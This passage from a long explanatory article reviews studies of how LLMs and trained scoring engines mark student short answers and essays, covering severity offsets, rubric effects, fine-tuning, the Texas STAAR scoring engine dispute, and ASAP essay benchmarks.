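GPT credited the right number of answers overall, but nearly a third of those it credited were labelled incorrect. Qianwen, Alibaba's model, credited a third too few. Yet its average rating was only 0.17 points below GPT's on the four-point scale, and the two models' ratings correlated at 0.90. This small difference in ratings had a large effect on credit because the cut-off fell between the models' average ratings for answers labelled correct, which were 3.18 for GPT and 2.92 for Qianwen.

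### Rubrics that a model writes for itself

A false detection may come from a model using different criteria from the human's. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) asked Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, to write down the criteria it would use to grade answers to 12 questions. The questions asked American middle-school students to explain scientific phenomena, such as what happens to water particles when the water heats up. Each question had a human-written rubric made up of separate rules.

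In the first experiment, Mixtral wrote its own rules for each question, and a second language model judged which of them matched the human rules in meaning. The researchers measured the match with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when the two sets of rules coincide. Mixtral scored 0.66 when it was given the rubrics for the other 11 questions as examples. It scored 0.75 when it was also given a general description of each performance level for the question it was writing rules for, but the gain was not statistically significant.

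Including up to five student answers with their human scores had the opposite effect and cut F1 to 0.35. Mixtral's rules then tended to list what an answer should mention and leave out the relationship it should explain. For example, one rule required the student's model to show the kinetic energy of the water molecules before and after heating, but not to show whether the energy rises or falls. Students who mention kinetic energy often do understand it, so checking for the keyword works as a shortcut, but it would become less reliable if students learned that the keyword was enough.

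Xiaoming Zhai, who led the research, calls a related habit "over-inferring" in the University of Georgia's account of the study. When a student mentions that the temperature rises, the model gives the student credit for knowing that the particles move faster, which a human would not infer from the same words. The rules that Mixtral wrote sometimes relied on a similar inference. For a question about an inflated ball, the human rule required students to say that air particles move faster when warmed, while Mixtral's version said that they move more slowly when cold. The two statements are equivalent to a physicist, but as Wu and colleagues point out, a student who can describe one may not understand the other.

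In the second experiment, Mixtral graded 100 answers to each question using different rubrics. It agreed with the human score 33.5% of the time with no analytic rubric and about 50% of the time with the human one, though the paper's table gives 34.8% and 50.4%. The first figure is no better than guessing, because the researchers had balanced the answers across the score levels. Random marks would be right a third of the time on questions with three levels and half the time on those with two.

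Mixtral graded slightly more accurately with the best of its own rubrics (54.6%) than with the human one. Wu and colleagues suspect that the rubric's wording suited the model. They also report a correlation of 0.94 between how closely a rubric matched the human one and how accurately Mixtral graded with it, but there were only six rubric conditions, and four of them had accuracies between 48% and 51%. Having a rubric clearly helped a great deal, but how closely it resembled the human one may have mattered less.

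Over-inferring would inflate scores, while keyword matching could lower some by missing correct answers in everyday words. Wu and colleagues do not report whether Mixtral's marks were too high or too low on average. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six model configurations graded answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference as long as the graders still had the official answer, but removing both inflated the scores. However, models also wrote the answers, and students may make mistakes that models do not.

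Newer models given good grading materials agree with human raters much better than Mixtral did. In *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models the official rubric and sample answers at different score points for questions from Massachusetts's state science tests. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each reached a QWK of 0.82 or 0.83 with the official scores. The researchers describe Sonnet 4 as slightly more conservative than the human raters in science, but don't say by how much. Several of them work for a company that makes an AI grader.

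### Offsets that depend on the model, the topic and the answer

*Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) directly measures whether LLMs mark higher or lower than an instructor. It analyses 3,041 short answers to 50 computing questions at a Spanish university. An instructor marked each answer from 0 to 10, and three LLMs also marked each one. The LLMs received the question and the instructor's ideal answer, but no scored examples.

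| Model | Offset, all topics | Correlation with instructor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.55 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.06 | 0.82 |
| Qwen Flash | +1.28 | 0.79 |

The three models tracked the instructor's marks about equally well but differed by nearly two points in average severity. Alibaba's Qwen family, also called Qianwen, was the most generous of the three here but the strictest of three in Zhao and Li's comparison. Severity also varied by topic. Qwen's offset rose to +2.27 on questions about Spring Boot, a framework for building web applications. DeepSeek was lenient on those questions, at +0.32, but strict on software architecture, at −1.16.

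Zhao and colleagues also found that the LLMs' written comments pointed out misconceptions less often than the instructor's did. On answers the instructor marked between 0 and 2, the instructor's comments flagged a misconception 31.5% of the time and the models' only 5% to 7% of the time. The researchers counted these by searching for words such as "incorrect", so they may have missed tactful corrections. These models could comment on any aspect of an answer, whereas those in the evolution study had to decide whether a particular misconception was present, and reported it too often. LLMs may therefore grade more harshly when the rubric names an error than when they have to notice it themselves, though nobody has tested this on the same answers.

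How closely a model agrees with human graders can depend as much on the quality of the answer as on the topic. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) compared graders on 152 Israeli high-school students' answers to two biology questions, on why smoking and anaemia make exercise harder. Each answer could earn credit for ten ideas. The LLMs received ten scored examples per idea, while a smaller language model had been fine-tuned on answers from 669 earlier students. On partly correct answers, for which an expert had credited between four and seven ideas, GPT-5.2 disagreed with the expert on an average of 2.2 to 3.0 ideas per answer, compared with at most half an idea for a second human.

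These counts include disagreements in either direction, but only one direction is possible at the ends of the scale. Every disagreement is a false credit if the expert credited none of the ten ideas, and a missed credit if the expert credited all ten.

| Grader | False credits when none were deserved: smoking / anaemia | Missed credits when all ten were deserved: smoking / anaemia |
|---|---|---|
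| Second human | 0 / 0 | 0.09 / 0.09 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.09 / 0.17 | 0.27 / 1.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.10 / 0.71 | 0.09 / 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.80 / 5.57 | 0.09 / 2.18 |

GPT-5.2 credited the weakest answers with up to about one idea too many but missed almost nothing in the best ones. The fine-tuned model was close to the expert on the weakest answers but missed more than one idea in the best answers about anaemia. Regression to the mean can't explain much of this, since the second human's marks stayed close to the expert's for both the weakest and the best answers. On the anaemia question, Claude credited more than half the ideas to answers that contained none of them, though it was reasonably accurate on the very similar smoking question. The prompts had been developed for GPT-4o, which may partly explain this. Each average also comes from few answers, because the 152 answers were spread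 over eleven score levels.

Gurin Schleifer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which GPT-4 graded short answers too leniently in Finnish university courses and in introductory physics, and one in medical education in which LLMs were lenient in some courses and strict in others. In the more recent *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions* (2025), the LLM was only slightly stricter than a human grader, and the shares of answers they marked fully correct differed by at most 3%.

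In *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash were stricter than the human grader on four homework assignments. The gap was widest for students with low marks, which is the opposite of compression. The researchers compared the errors that the human and the models had recorded for each question, and most of the errors that only the models had recorded were real.

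## School essays scored by trained models and by ChatGPT

Raters usually mark school essays for overall quality rather than against a list of expected ideas, so a machine's general standard can differ widely from theirs. *ChatGPT vs. Machine Learning* (Kim, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with four trained scorers on marks of this kind and found that the trained scorers came much closer to the raters. The paper gives no average marks, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT was generous or harsh, but its error figures limit how far ChatGPT's average could have been from the raters'.

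### Two sets of essays

In the first set, 2,687 students in grades 4 to 7 argued about whether their schools should use iPads. Their essays averaged 128 words, and the researchers kept even one-word answers such as "yes". Seven research assistants marked them from 1 to 7. The second set, which came from a public collection, contained 1,800 essays by tenth-graders about censorship in libraries. These averaged 419 words, and trained raters had marked them from 1 to 6.

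For the trained scorers, Kim and colleagues turned each essay into 315 numbers, such as its word count, its emotional tone and how well its sentences connect. After dropping redundant ones, they kept 265 for the iPad essays and 282 for the censorship essays. All four scorers used decision trees, which sort essays into groups with a series of questions, such as whether an essay has more than 150 words, and predict the average human mark of the training essays in each group. Two were random forests, which average the predictions of many trees. The other two used boosting, which adds small trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors. The researchers trained each scorer on 80% of the essays, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for 100 random splits.

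ChatGPT here means a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, several generations behind current models. Its base prompt contained the rubric, which ran to 46 words for iPads and 803 for censorship. A second prompt added one scored essay for each score level, and a third also reminded the model to consider the criteria and the examples. Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 91 iPad essays and, separately, on a smaller set of censorship essays, and tried all three prompts again. (They give the size of the smaller set as 65, but their counts for each score add up to 73.)

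The table shows R², discussed below, and the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is roughly the size of a typical error, in marks.

| Grader | iPads: R² | iPads: RMSE | Censorship: R² | Censorship: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tree models | 0.71–0.72 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.50–0.51 |
| ChatGPT, base prompt | 0.38 | 1.12 | 0.26 | 1.22 |
| ChatGPT, with examples | 0.17 | 1.66 | 0.24 | 1.49 |
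| ChatGPT, examples and reminder | 0.16 | 1.45 | 0.28 | 1.47 |
| Fine-tuned, base prompt | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuned, with examples | 0.27 | 2.00 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuned, examples and reminder | 0.36 | 1.57 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The tree models needed only about 134 iPad essays or 180 censorship essays to beat every version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT was better at identifying which side of the iPad question a student took (80% to 88% accuracy, against 79% to 81% for the tree models), presumably because word counts and tone are a poor guide to what someone is arguing for.

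### Why a trained scorer matches its raters' average

A regression with a single feature shows why trained scorers rarely have an offset. Suppose a scorer predicts marks from length alone, using the formula a + b × length, with length in hundreds of words. Least-squares fitting chooses the a and b that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

Σ(a + b × lengthᵢ − human markᵢ)²

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to a is zero:

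2 × Σ(a + b × lengthᵢ − human markᵢ) = 0

The expression in brackets is the error on one essay, so the errors add up to zero and the average predicted mark equals the average human mark. If the errors didn't add up to zero, changing the intercept, a, could reduce the squared error by moving every prediction up or down by the same amount.

For the five essays below, the best values are a = 2.2 and b = 0.6.

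| Words | Human mark | Predicted mark | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| 200 | 2 | 3.4 | +1.4 |
| 300 | 6 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| 400 | 4 | 4.6 | +0.6 |
| 500 | 5 | 5.2 | +0.2 |
| Mean | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.41 | 0.85 | 1.13 |

The predictions have the right average but too little spread. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero makes the errors uncorrelated with length, and therefore with the predictions. The variance of the human marks is then the variance of the predictions plus the variance of the errors, here 2.00 = 0.72 + 1.28. R² is the predictions' share, 0.72 ÷ 2.00 = 0.36. The SD of the predictions is √0.36 = 0.6 times the SD of the human marks, so the weakest essay gets 1.4 marks too many and the strongest gets 2 too few.

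When raters put an essay one mark above the mean, the model's prediction is on average only R² marks above it. With the tree models' R² values, an essay that raters put two marks above the mean would be scored about 0.6 marks below the raters' mark on iPads and 0.8 below on censorship. Part of that gap is regression to the mean caused by chance errors in the human marks, but a scorer whose average mark matches the raters' can still give marks too close to the mean.

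Decision trees match the average mark for the same reason regression does. A tree sorts essays into groups and predicts the average mark of each group's training essays, so the errors within each group add up to zero. Forests and boosting make the match slightly less exact, and new essays add chance variation. For 537 test essays and an RMSE of 0.61, the average error would typically be about 0.03 marks. A scorer that must choose one whole score instead of predicting an average can still score too high or too low overall, as the cut-off example for the science teachers showed.

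### How large ChatGPT's offset could have been

Nothing in a prompt makes ChatGPT's average score match the raters' average. Kim and colleagues don't report the SD of the raters' marks, but we can estimate it from the tree models' results. If those models' scores have no average offset, their squared RMSE equals the part of the variance in the raters' marks that they don't explain. The variance for the iPad essays is therefore about 0.61² ÷ (1 − 0.71), or 1.28, which gives an SD of 1.13. The same calculation gives an SD of about 0.78 for the censorship essays.

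A grader that gave every essay the raters' average mark would have an RMSE equal to the SD of the raters' marks. ChatGPT's best RMSE on the iPad essays, 1.12, was about the same as that, and all six versions did worse than such a grader on the censorship essays. With the base prompt, ChatGPT's marks on the iPad essays correlated with the raters' at about 0.62, so it could tell good essays from bad ones to some extent. Much of its error came from the level or spread of its marks.

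Kim and colleagues describe R² as the share of variance explained, but ChatGPT's values only make sense as squared correlations. An RMSE of 1.66 against an SD of 1.13 would explain less than nothing. Squared correlations ignore offset and spread, while RMSE includes both, so together they bound the offset. Rearranging the earlier formula for the mean squared error gives

mean squared error = offset² + (machine SD − r × human SD)² + (1 − r²) × human variance

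where r is the correlation. The last term is the error that would remain after the best possible straight-line correction. For the base prompt on iPads, the total is 1.25 and the last term is 0.79, which leaves 0.46 for offset and spread together. If all of it were offset, ChatGPT would have been about 0.7 marks too high or too low.

| Largest possible offset, in marks | iPads | iPads, fine-tuned | Censorship | Censorship, fine-tuned |
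|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| With examples | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Examples and reminder | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

These are upper limits, and the true offsets could be much smaller if ChatGPT's marks were too widely spread. For the fine-tuned model with examples, the iPad marks also have a plausible lower limit. Their offset was at least one full mark unless their SD was above 2, which is the SD of marks spread evenly across all seven scores. The published figures can't show whether these marks were too high or too low on average.

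A straight-line correction, the idea behind adjusting a grader with anchor essays, could have cut the base prompt's error on the iPad essays from 1.12 to about 0.89. That is still well above the trees' 0.61, because this kind of correction doesn't improve the order in which ChatGPT ranked the essays.

### What fine-tuning does to the offset

Fine-tuning on scored essays makes a language model more likely to give each essay the mark a human gave it. With enough examples, the model's average probability for each mark comes to match how often that mark appears in the examples. If a quarter of the essays got a 4, the model gives a 4 an average probability of about a quarter. This should pull the offset towards zero, much as the intercept does in a regression.

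The way the model turns probabilities into marks can reintroduce some of the offset. Kim and colleagues set ChatGPT to give its most probable answer. If it assigned a probability of 40% to a 3, 35% to a 4 and 25% to a 5, it would output 3, although the average mark weighted by probability is 3.85.

The choice of fine-tuning essays matters too. For the iPad topic, Kim and colleagues picked 13 essays at each score from 1 to 7. These scores average 4 regardless of the raters' overall average, and their standard deviation is 2, compared with about 1.13 in the real distribution. A model that reproduced this balanced distribution would give far too many 1s and 7s. The example essays in the prompts were balanced in the same way, and adding them to the base prompt raised the error on both topics, with and without fine-tuning.

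Kim and colleagues suspect that choosing examples at random hurt the results, but the equal quotas may have hurt more. The quotas can't be the whole explanation, because the censorship set was also too spread out (an SD of about 1.4 against 0.78), and fine-tuning still reduced the error there with every prompt. Fine-tuning on a plain random sample of essays would show how much the quotas mattered.

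Fine-tuned models can do better than this. Measurement Incorporated's *Research & Expertise* page describes a comparison in which a fine-tuned model came closest to the level of agreement between two human raters. A carefully prompted GPT-4o approached the accuracy of a feature-based engine and of human raters. All of the models showed some differences between student groups.

### When the offset comes back

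A trained model learns to mark as strictly as its human raters, so comparing its marks with theirs can't show whether the raters were too strict or too generous. In *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring*, the Center for Assessment therefore asks for explicit evidence that the human marks used to train and check a machine are valid.

The match also holds only for essays like the training essays. If next year's students wrote 100 words more without writing any better, the five-essay scorer above would add 0.6 to every mark. A change in students' ability can also produce an offset. If raters would put a school one mark above the training average, the censorship scorers, with an R² of about 0.58, would put it only about 0.6 above, an offset of −0.4, and a school one mark below average would get an offset of +0.4. The real effect would be somewhat smaller, because chance errors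 in human marks largely cancel out across a school.

A new rubric can also create an offset, because a scorer trained under the old one keeps applying the old standard. The Center for Assessment warns of a broader problem, that a machine trained on one question often works poorly on others, so every question becomes "its own research project". It also reports that score quality falls when the distribution of students' scores changes.

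### Checking an engine before it counts

Testing organisations check for offsets by having humans mark a sample of answers without seeing the machine's scores. A 2012 framework by David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer set the usual limit on the standardised mean difference, 0.15 in either direction. If marks followed a bell curve, half the students passed and the machine's mark decided the whole result, a shift of 0.15 SD would change the pass rate by about six percentage points. Under the same framework, QWK should be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the figure for two humans.

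Texas has published an unusually detailed set of these checks. Its state tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), have used an automated scoring engine for most written answers since December 2023. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million answers to 24 reading and writing questions. Humans gave the final score for about 28% of those answers. The engine is a trained scoring model. Its developer, Cambium Assessment, first trained it on answers from earlier trials, then retrained it on human-scored answers from the spring 2024 test so that it would reflect how students were writing and raters were scoring that year.

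Human raters marked a random sample of about a tenth of the answers. They also marked answers that the engine flagged as unusual or scored with the least confidence, and their marks replaced the engine's. On the random sample, every question stayed within the 0.15 limit. Each essay score in the table is the sum of two parts, a score out of six for ideas and a score out of four for conventions such as grammar and spelling.

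| Grade | Human average, out of 10 | Engine average | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.47 | 3.38 | −0.09 |
| 4 | 4.30 | 4.51 | +0.21 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 3.08 | +0.08 |
| 6 | 4.21 | 4.11 | −0.10 |
| 7 | 4.50 | 4.69 | +0.19 |
| 8 | 4.84 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| 9 | 4.39 | 4.36 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 5.02 | 5.22 | +0.20 |

The engine scored the essays about 0.05 points out of ten higher than the humans did, on average. It had been trained on some of these essays, but on held-out essays its average differed from the humans' by at most 0.08 SD for either part of the score. The largest standardised difference was on a two-point reading question in grade 3, where the engine averaged 0.05 points above the humans on held-out answers from early in the testing period and 0.10 points (0.13 SD) above them across the whole random sample. The early answers may not have been quite typical of the later ones.

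The engine differed much more from human raters on the answers where its confidence was lowest. On these, its average score for conventions in grade 9 was 1.83, compared with 2.27 from humans, and its average for ideas in grade 4 was 2.52, compared with 2.09. Sending these answers to human raters kept the errors out of students' results.

The agency repeated the checks for girls, boys, Black, Latino and White students, economically disadvantaged students and English learners. Every question met the 0.15 limit in every group, although one fell short on exact agreement for boys and one for English learners. These checks compare the machine with human raters, so they can't detect bias that both share.

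The engine also automatically gave a zero to essays of eight words or fewer and to those that mostly copied the passage or the question, and no human routinely reviewed these zeros. In grade 3, the two rules applied to 15% of all essays. The agency left these essays out of its comparisons, so the offsets in the table don't reflect any genuine essays that the rules wrongly scored as zero.

### The Texas dispute

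Dallas's superintendent told NBC DFW that 45% to 50% of the district's students, depending on grade, were scoring zero on written answers. Texas uses the test results to grade schools from A to F, and several districts sued in 2024. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that they blamed low reading scores on the new scoring system.

The spring 2024 figures are evidence against that explanation, at least for the state as a whole, because human raters gave the same essays almost equally low scores. In grade 5, the human scores averaged 3 out of 10. The rubric also allows a genuine attempt to score zero, and a zero for ideas forces a zero for conventions. However, the engine was trained on scores from the state's own raters. If those raters had become stricter than in earlier years, the engine would have become stricter too, and comparing its scores with theirs would not reveal the change.

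The districts also pointed to rescoring. According to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), Dallas sent 5,420 tests for human rescoring in 2025, and 35% received higher scores. Statewide, scores had changed on 28% of the roughly 21,600 tests submitted by then. CBS News Texas's *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA* reported that six schools gained a letter grade on appeal and 38 others rose within their grade.

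These percentages are much weaker evidence of harsh marking than they seem, because a rescore could raise a mark but never lower it, and districts chose which tests to send. In spring 2024, the engine and the humans gave different scores for ideas to about 46% of the essays in the random sample, and the engine scored higher almost as often as it scored lower. If all of those sampled essays had been rescored under the same rule, close to a quarter would have gained points for ideas alone, even though the engine's average score was almost the same as the humans'.

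The Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals ruled against the districts on 3 July 2025 in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District*. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether the engine and a human agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right. He also quoted Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor and adviser to Texas on its tests, who attributed the low scores to a real decline in achievement. Rescoring in one of the agency's annual reviews of test scores raised the ratings of nine schools and five districts, but the agency said the engine had scored none of the regraded answers, according to The Texas Tribune.

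The third-grade results from Dallas are harder to explain. Of about 450 third-grade tests that the district submitted in 2025, 85% gained points, and nearly 40% gained four or more on a ten-point scale. But in the 2024 random sample, the engine and the humans differed by two or more points on either part of the third-grade essay only about 7% of the time. The district may have carefully selected badly marked essays, which could explain some of the difference, since a few hundred of them would barely change a state average based on more than 350,000 tests. The automatic zeros are another possible cause, if the same rules still applied in 2025. Rescoring a random sample of third-grade essays, including the automatic zeros, and letting marks fall as well as rise would show whether the engine's scores were off in general or seriously wrong on a small number of essays.

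## American school essays graded without training: harsh on errors, generous to short essays

Texas's engine is trained on scores from the state's own raters. Researchers who gave American school essays to LLMs without such training have mostly found the models stricter than human raters, sometimes by more than two points on a six-point scale. The models are harshest on grammar and spelling, but they can be lenient on short, thin essays.

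### Two tasks and three early models

Much of the evidence comes from ASAP, a public collection of about 13,000 essays by American students in grades 7 to 10, from a 2012 competition in automated scoring. In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, Kundu and Barbosa (2024) used two of its eight tasks. The 1,783 eighth-graders in Task 1 wrote to a newspaper about the effects of computers, and raters gave each letter a single mark from 1 to 6. The 1,569 seventh-graders in Task 7 wrote a story about patience, and raters gave 0 to 3 points each for ideas, organisation, style and conventions. Two raters marked every essay. The models received the question, the rubric and the essay, but no scored examples.

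| Grader | Letters: mean (1–6) | Offset | Stories: mean (0–12) | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human raters | 4.26, 4.27 | | 8.02, 8.04 | |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.90 | −2.4 | 2.07 | −6.0 |
| Llama 2 | 3.62 | −0.6 | 2.66 | −5.4 |
| Llama 3 | 2.55 | −1.7 | 6.05 | −2.0 |

Llama 3's scores were much closer than Llama 2's to the raters' scores on the stories, but further from them on the letters. GPT-3.5 scored good letters only slightly higher than bad ones. It gave an average of 1.2 to letters that raters scored between 1 and 2, and 2.0 to those they scored between 4 and 6.

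On the stories, the gap was wider for language than for ideas. Llama 2's average was 1.0 point below the raters' on ideas, 1.4 below on conventions and 1.8 below on style. Kundu and Barbosa suggest that the models applied the rubric's spelling and grammar requirements, while the raters often overlooked mistakes. As evidence, they report that human marks on the letters rose slightly with the number of misspellings (correlations of 0.11 to 0.16), while GPT-3.5's fell slightly (−0.12 to −0.15).

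The evidence about human raters is weak there, because the researchers counted mistakes without dividing by length. A longer letter has room for more mistakes, and the raters' marks correlated at about 0.75 with length, so even raters who disliked every misspelling could have produced a positive correlation between mistakes and marks. Mistakes per hundred words would have been a fairer measure.

### Newer models on the same essays

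*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, tested six models on both tasks: GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 4 Scout. It added 1,917 essays from DREsS, a collection written by undergraduates learning English as a foreign language. Raters score each of these essays from 1 to 5 on content, organisation and language, so totals run from 3 to 15.

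The two human raters' marks correlated with each other at 0.72 on both ASAP tasks. The models' marks correlated with the first rater's at 0.12 to 0.57 on the letters and 0.22 to 0.49 on the stories. On DREsS, the models' correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.46.

The paper plots the signed differences at each human score but gives no average offsets. Its other numbers allow an estimate for the letters. An offset can't be larger than the mean absolute error, the average size of the errors regardless of direction. The formula for QWK also gives the offset once the spread of the machine's marks is known. The estimates below assume an SD between 0.5 and 1.0, roughly the range in the 2024 study.

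| Model | Correlation with rater | Mean absolute error, in points | Estimated offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 2.80 | about −2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 1.30 | −0.9 to −1.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.34 | 1.20 | −1.0 to −1.2 |
| Llama 2 | 0.54 | 1.00 | −0.8 to −1.0 |
| Llama 3 | 0.57 | 1.25 | −0.8 to −1.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.47 | 1.85 | −1.3 to −1.9 |

GPT-3.5 gave almost nothing but 1s and 2s, so nearly all its errors were in the same direction and its offset is close to its mean absolute error. Llama 3's average was 1.7 points below the raters' in 2024, but here it was at most about 1.3 points below. The essays and the model were the same, so the new prompt wording, or some other detail of the set-up, must have raised its average by at least 0.4 points.

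The models also tended to mark the stories lower than the raters did. On DREsS, Llama 2 was generous at most score levels, while the other five models were generous to essays that human raters marked low and harsh on essays they marked high.

Mathew and colleagues tried two other prompts. One told the model which grade the student was in. If the models were harsh because they held thirteen-year-olds to an adult standard, this should have helped, but it made little difference for most of them. (In the 2024 study, the same information actually lowered Llama 3's marks on the stories.)

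The other prompt included two essays with their human scores. On the two ASAP tasks, it reduced the average error of all six models. Llama 3's error on the stories fell from about 3.0 points to 1.7. Some of the gain clearly came from changes in the level or spread of the marks, because on the letters Llama 2's average error fell from 1.0 to 0.8 even though its correlation with the rater dropped from 0.54 to 0.45. Mathew and colleagues call the gains from this prompt modest and inconsistent, which fits DREsS better than the ASAP tasks.

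### Short essays and small mistakes

The higher the human mark, the lower the models' marks generally were relative to it. This is partly regression to the mean and partly an effect of the scale's limits. The models could be generous to the weakest letters and still be harsh on average because only 28 of the 1,783 letters were in the lowest band, between 1 and 2.

Mathew and colleagues read some of the essays to find out why the largest disagreements occurred. One, from DREsS, is a few ungrammatical sentences recommending exercise as a hobby for students. The human rater gave it the minimum of 3 out of 15, and the six models gave it between 4.5 and 7.5. GPT-4.1's comment criticised nearly everything but credited the essay for answering the question and linking exercise to health. Another essay, a lively story about waiting for a new puppy, got 12 out of 12 from the rater and from Llama 2.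 The other five models gave it between 7 and 9, with points off for organisation, style or conventions.

From essays like these, the researchers conclude that LLMs score short or undeveloped essays too high when they address the question, and well-developed essays too low when they contain minor language errors. They confirmed that essays with higher human marks are longer, and that even those with top marks contain mistakes, mostly in spelling. But they did not compare essays of similar quality with more and fewer mistakes, and they acknowledge that existing datasets can't show whether raters forgive small errors in a well-argued essay.

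The ASAP texts may also make the models look harsher than they are. To protect students' privacy, the people who prepared the collection replaced names and some other words with placeholders such as "@CAPS1". The raters presumably marked the original essays, but the models saw the placeholders, and GPT-5 mini listed them among one story's errors. The rater gave that story 12 out of 12, and GPT-5 mini gave it 3. The text is a few broken lines about a zombie film, dotted with question marks, and looks like a failed transcription of a longer essay. If so, the rater and the model marked different texts.

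### What the models' comments show about their marks

Mathew and colleagues also checked whether the models' comments matched their marks. They searched the comments for terms linked to each trait, such as "spelling" or "topic sentence", and used a sentiment classifier to label each mention as praise or criticism. Essays with higher marks generally received more praise and less criticism, most clearly on DREsS.

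They then trained a separate model to predict each LLM's marks from how often the LLM praised or criticised each trait, and measured how much each count affected the prediction. On the stories, praise for ideas mattered most by far for GPT-4.1. For GPT-3.5, criticism of conventions, style and organisation mattered most, which may be one reason it marked so harshly.

Llama 3's comments also reflect real mistakes. In the 2024 study, stories contained an average of 6.3 misspellings when the comments mentioned "several", "numerous" or similar, and 2.4 when the comments mentioned none. The average marks for these two groups were 4.8 and 6.8. Stories whose comments mentioned misspellings without such a word had an average mark of 6.5, so a few misspellings seem to have lowered marks only slightly.

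However, a comment that matches a mark doesn't necessarily explain it. The prompt asked for the score before the explanation, and an LLM generates text in order, so the explanation may have been written to fit the score. This applies less to GPT-5 mini, which can reason before it answers. Asking for the comment first and seeing whether the marks change would help to show how much the criticism affects the marks.

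### Marks for separate traits

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) measured offsets directly and on far more essays. It used 24,728 essays from ASAP 2.0, a newer collection in which American students in grades 6 to 10 argue from a source text and receive one overall mark from 1 to 6. It also used 6,482 essays from ELLIPSE, whose writers are learning English, and 8,487 from DREsS. Raters mark six traits in ELLIPSE and three in DREsS, each from 1 to 5.

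Five open-weight models graded the essays without examples. A short prompt named only the traits and the scale, and a long one contained the full rubric. The table gives the offset for the short prompt first, then for the long one.

| Model | ASAP 2.0 | ELLIPSE | DREsS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.66 / −0.44 | −1.04 / −1.16 | −0.64 / −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.39 / −0.05 | −0.66 / −0.83 | −0.19 / −0.34 |
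| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.62 / −0.34 | −1.06 / −1.04 | −0.39 / −0.60 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −1.45 / −1.11 | −1.39 / −1.27 | −1.11 / −1.29 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −1.47 / −0.68 | −1.57 / −1.49 | −1.33 / −1.49 |

All thirty offsets are negative. The 405-billion-parameter Llama was harsher than the 70-billion one in every comparison.

On ASAP 2.0, the full rubric made every model less harsh, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama's QWK rose from 0.53 to 0.60. The rubric doesn't seem to have helped that model rank the essays, because the correlation calculated from QWK, the offset and the two standard deviations is about 0.6 under both prompts. The improvement came from the level and spread of the marks. On individual traits, however, the full rubric made the Llama models harsher in most cases. Kucia and colleagues suspect that long descriptions of several traits at once interfere with each other, but they did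 not test this.

The next table shows the 70-billion-parameter Llama's results for each trait with the short prompt. The correlations are again calculated from the published figures.

| Trait | Offset | QWK | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE: cohesion | −0.12 | 0.57 | about 0.58 |
| ELLIPSE: syntax | −0.48 | 0.41 | about 0.55 |
| ELLIPSE: vocabulary | −0.55 | 0.28 | about 0.44 |
| ELLIPSE: phraseology | −0.74 | 0.25 | about 0.47 |
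| ELLIPSE: grammar | −1.04 | 0.20 | about 0.50 |
| ELLIPSE: conventions | −1.05 | 0.22 | about 0.52 |
| DREsS: content | +0.18 | 0.39 | about 0.42 |
| DREsS: organisation | −0.24 | 0.39 | about 0.42 |
| DREsS: language | −0.50 | 0.46 | about 0.56 |

The model ranked essays almost as well on grammar as on cohesion. Its QWK was good for cohesion but poor for grammar, mostly because it marked grammar a full point too low. On DREsS, it ranked essays better on language, where it was harsh, than on content, where it was slightly generous.

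The models were also consistently harsh on grammar and conventions, by about one point with either prompt. Kucia and colleagues suggest that raters are more forgiving when an essay's message is clear. They also note that the prompts did not say who the writers were, so the models may have expected the English of an educated native speaker. Telling the models that the writers were learning English would be an easy way to test this.

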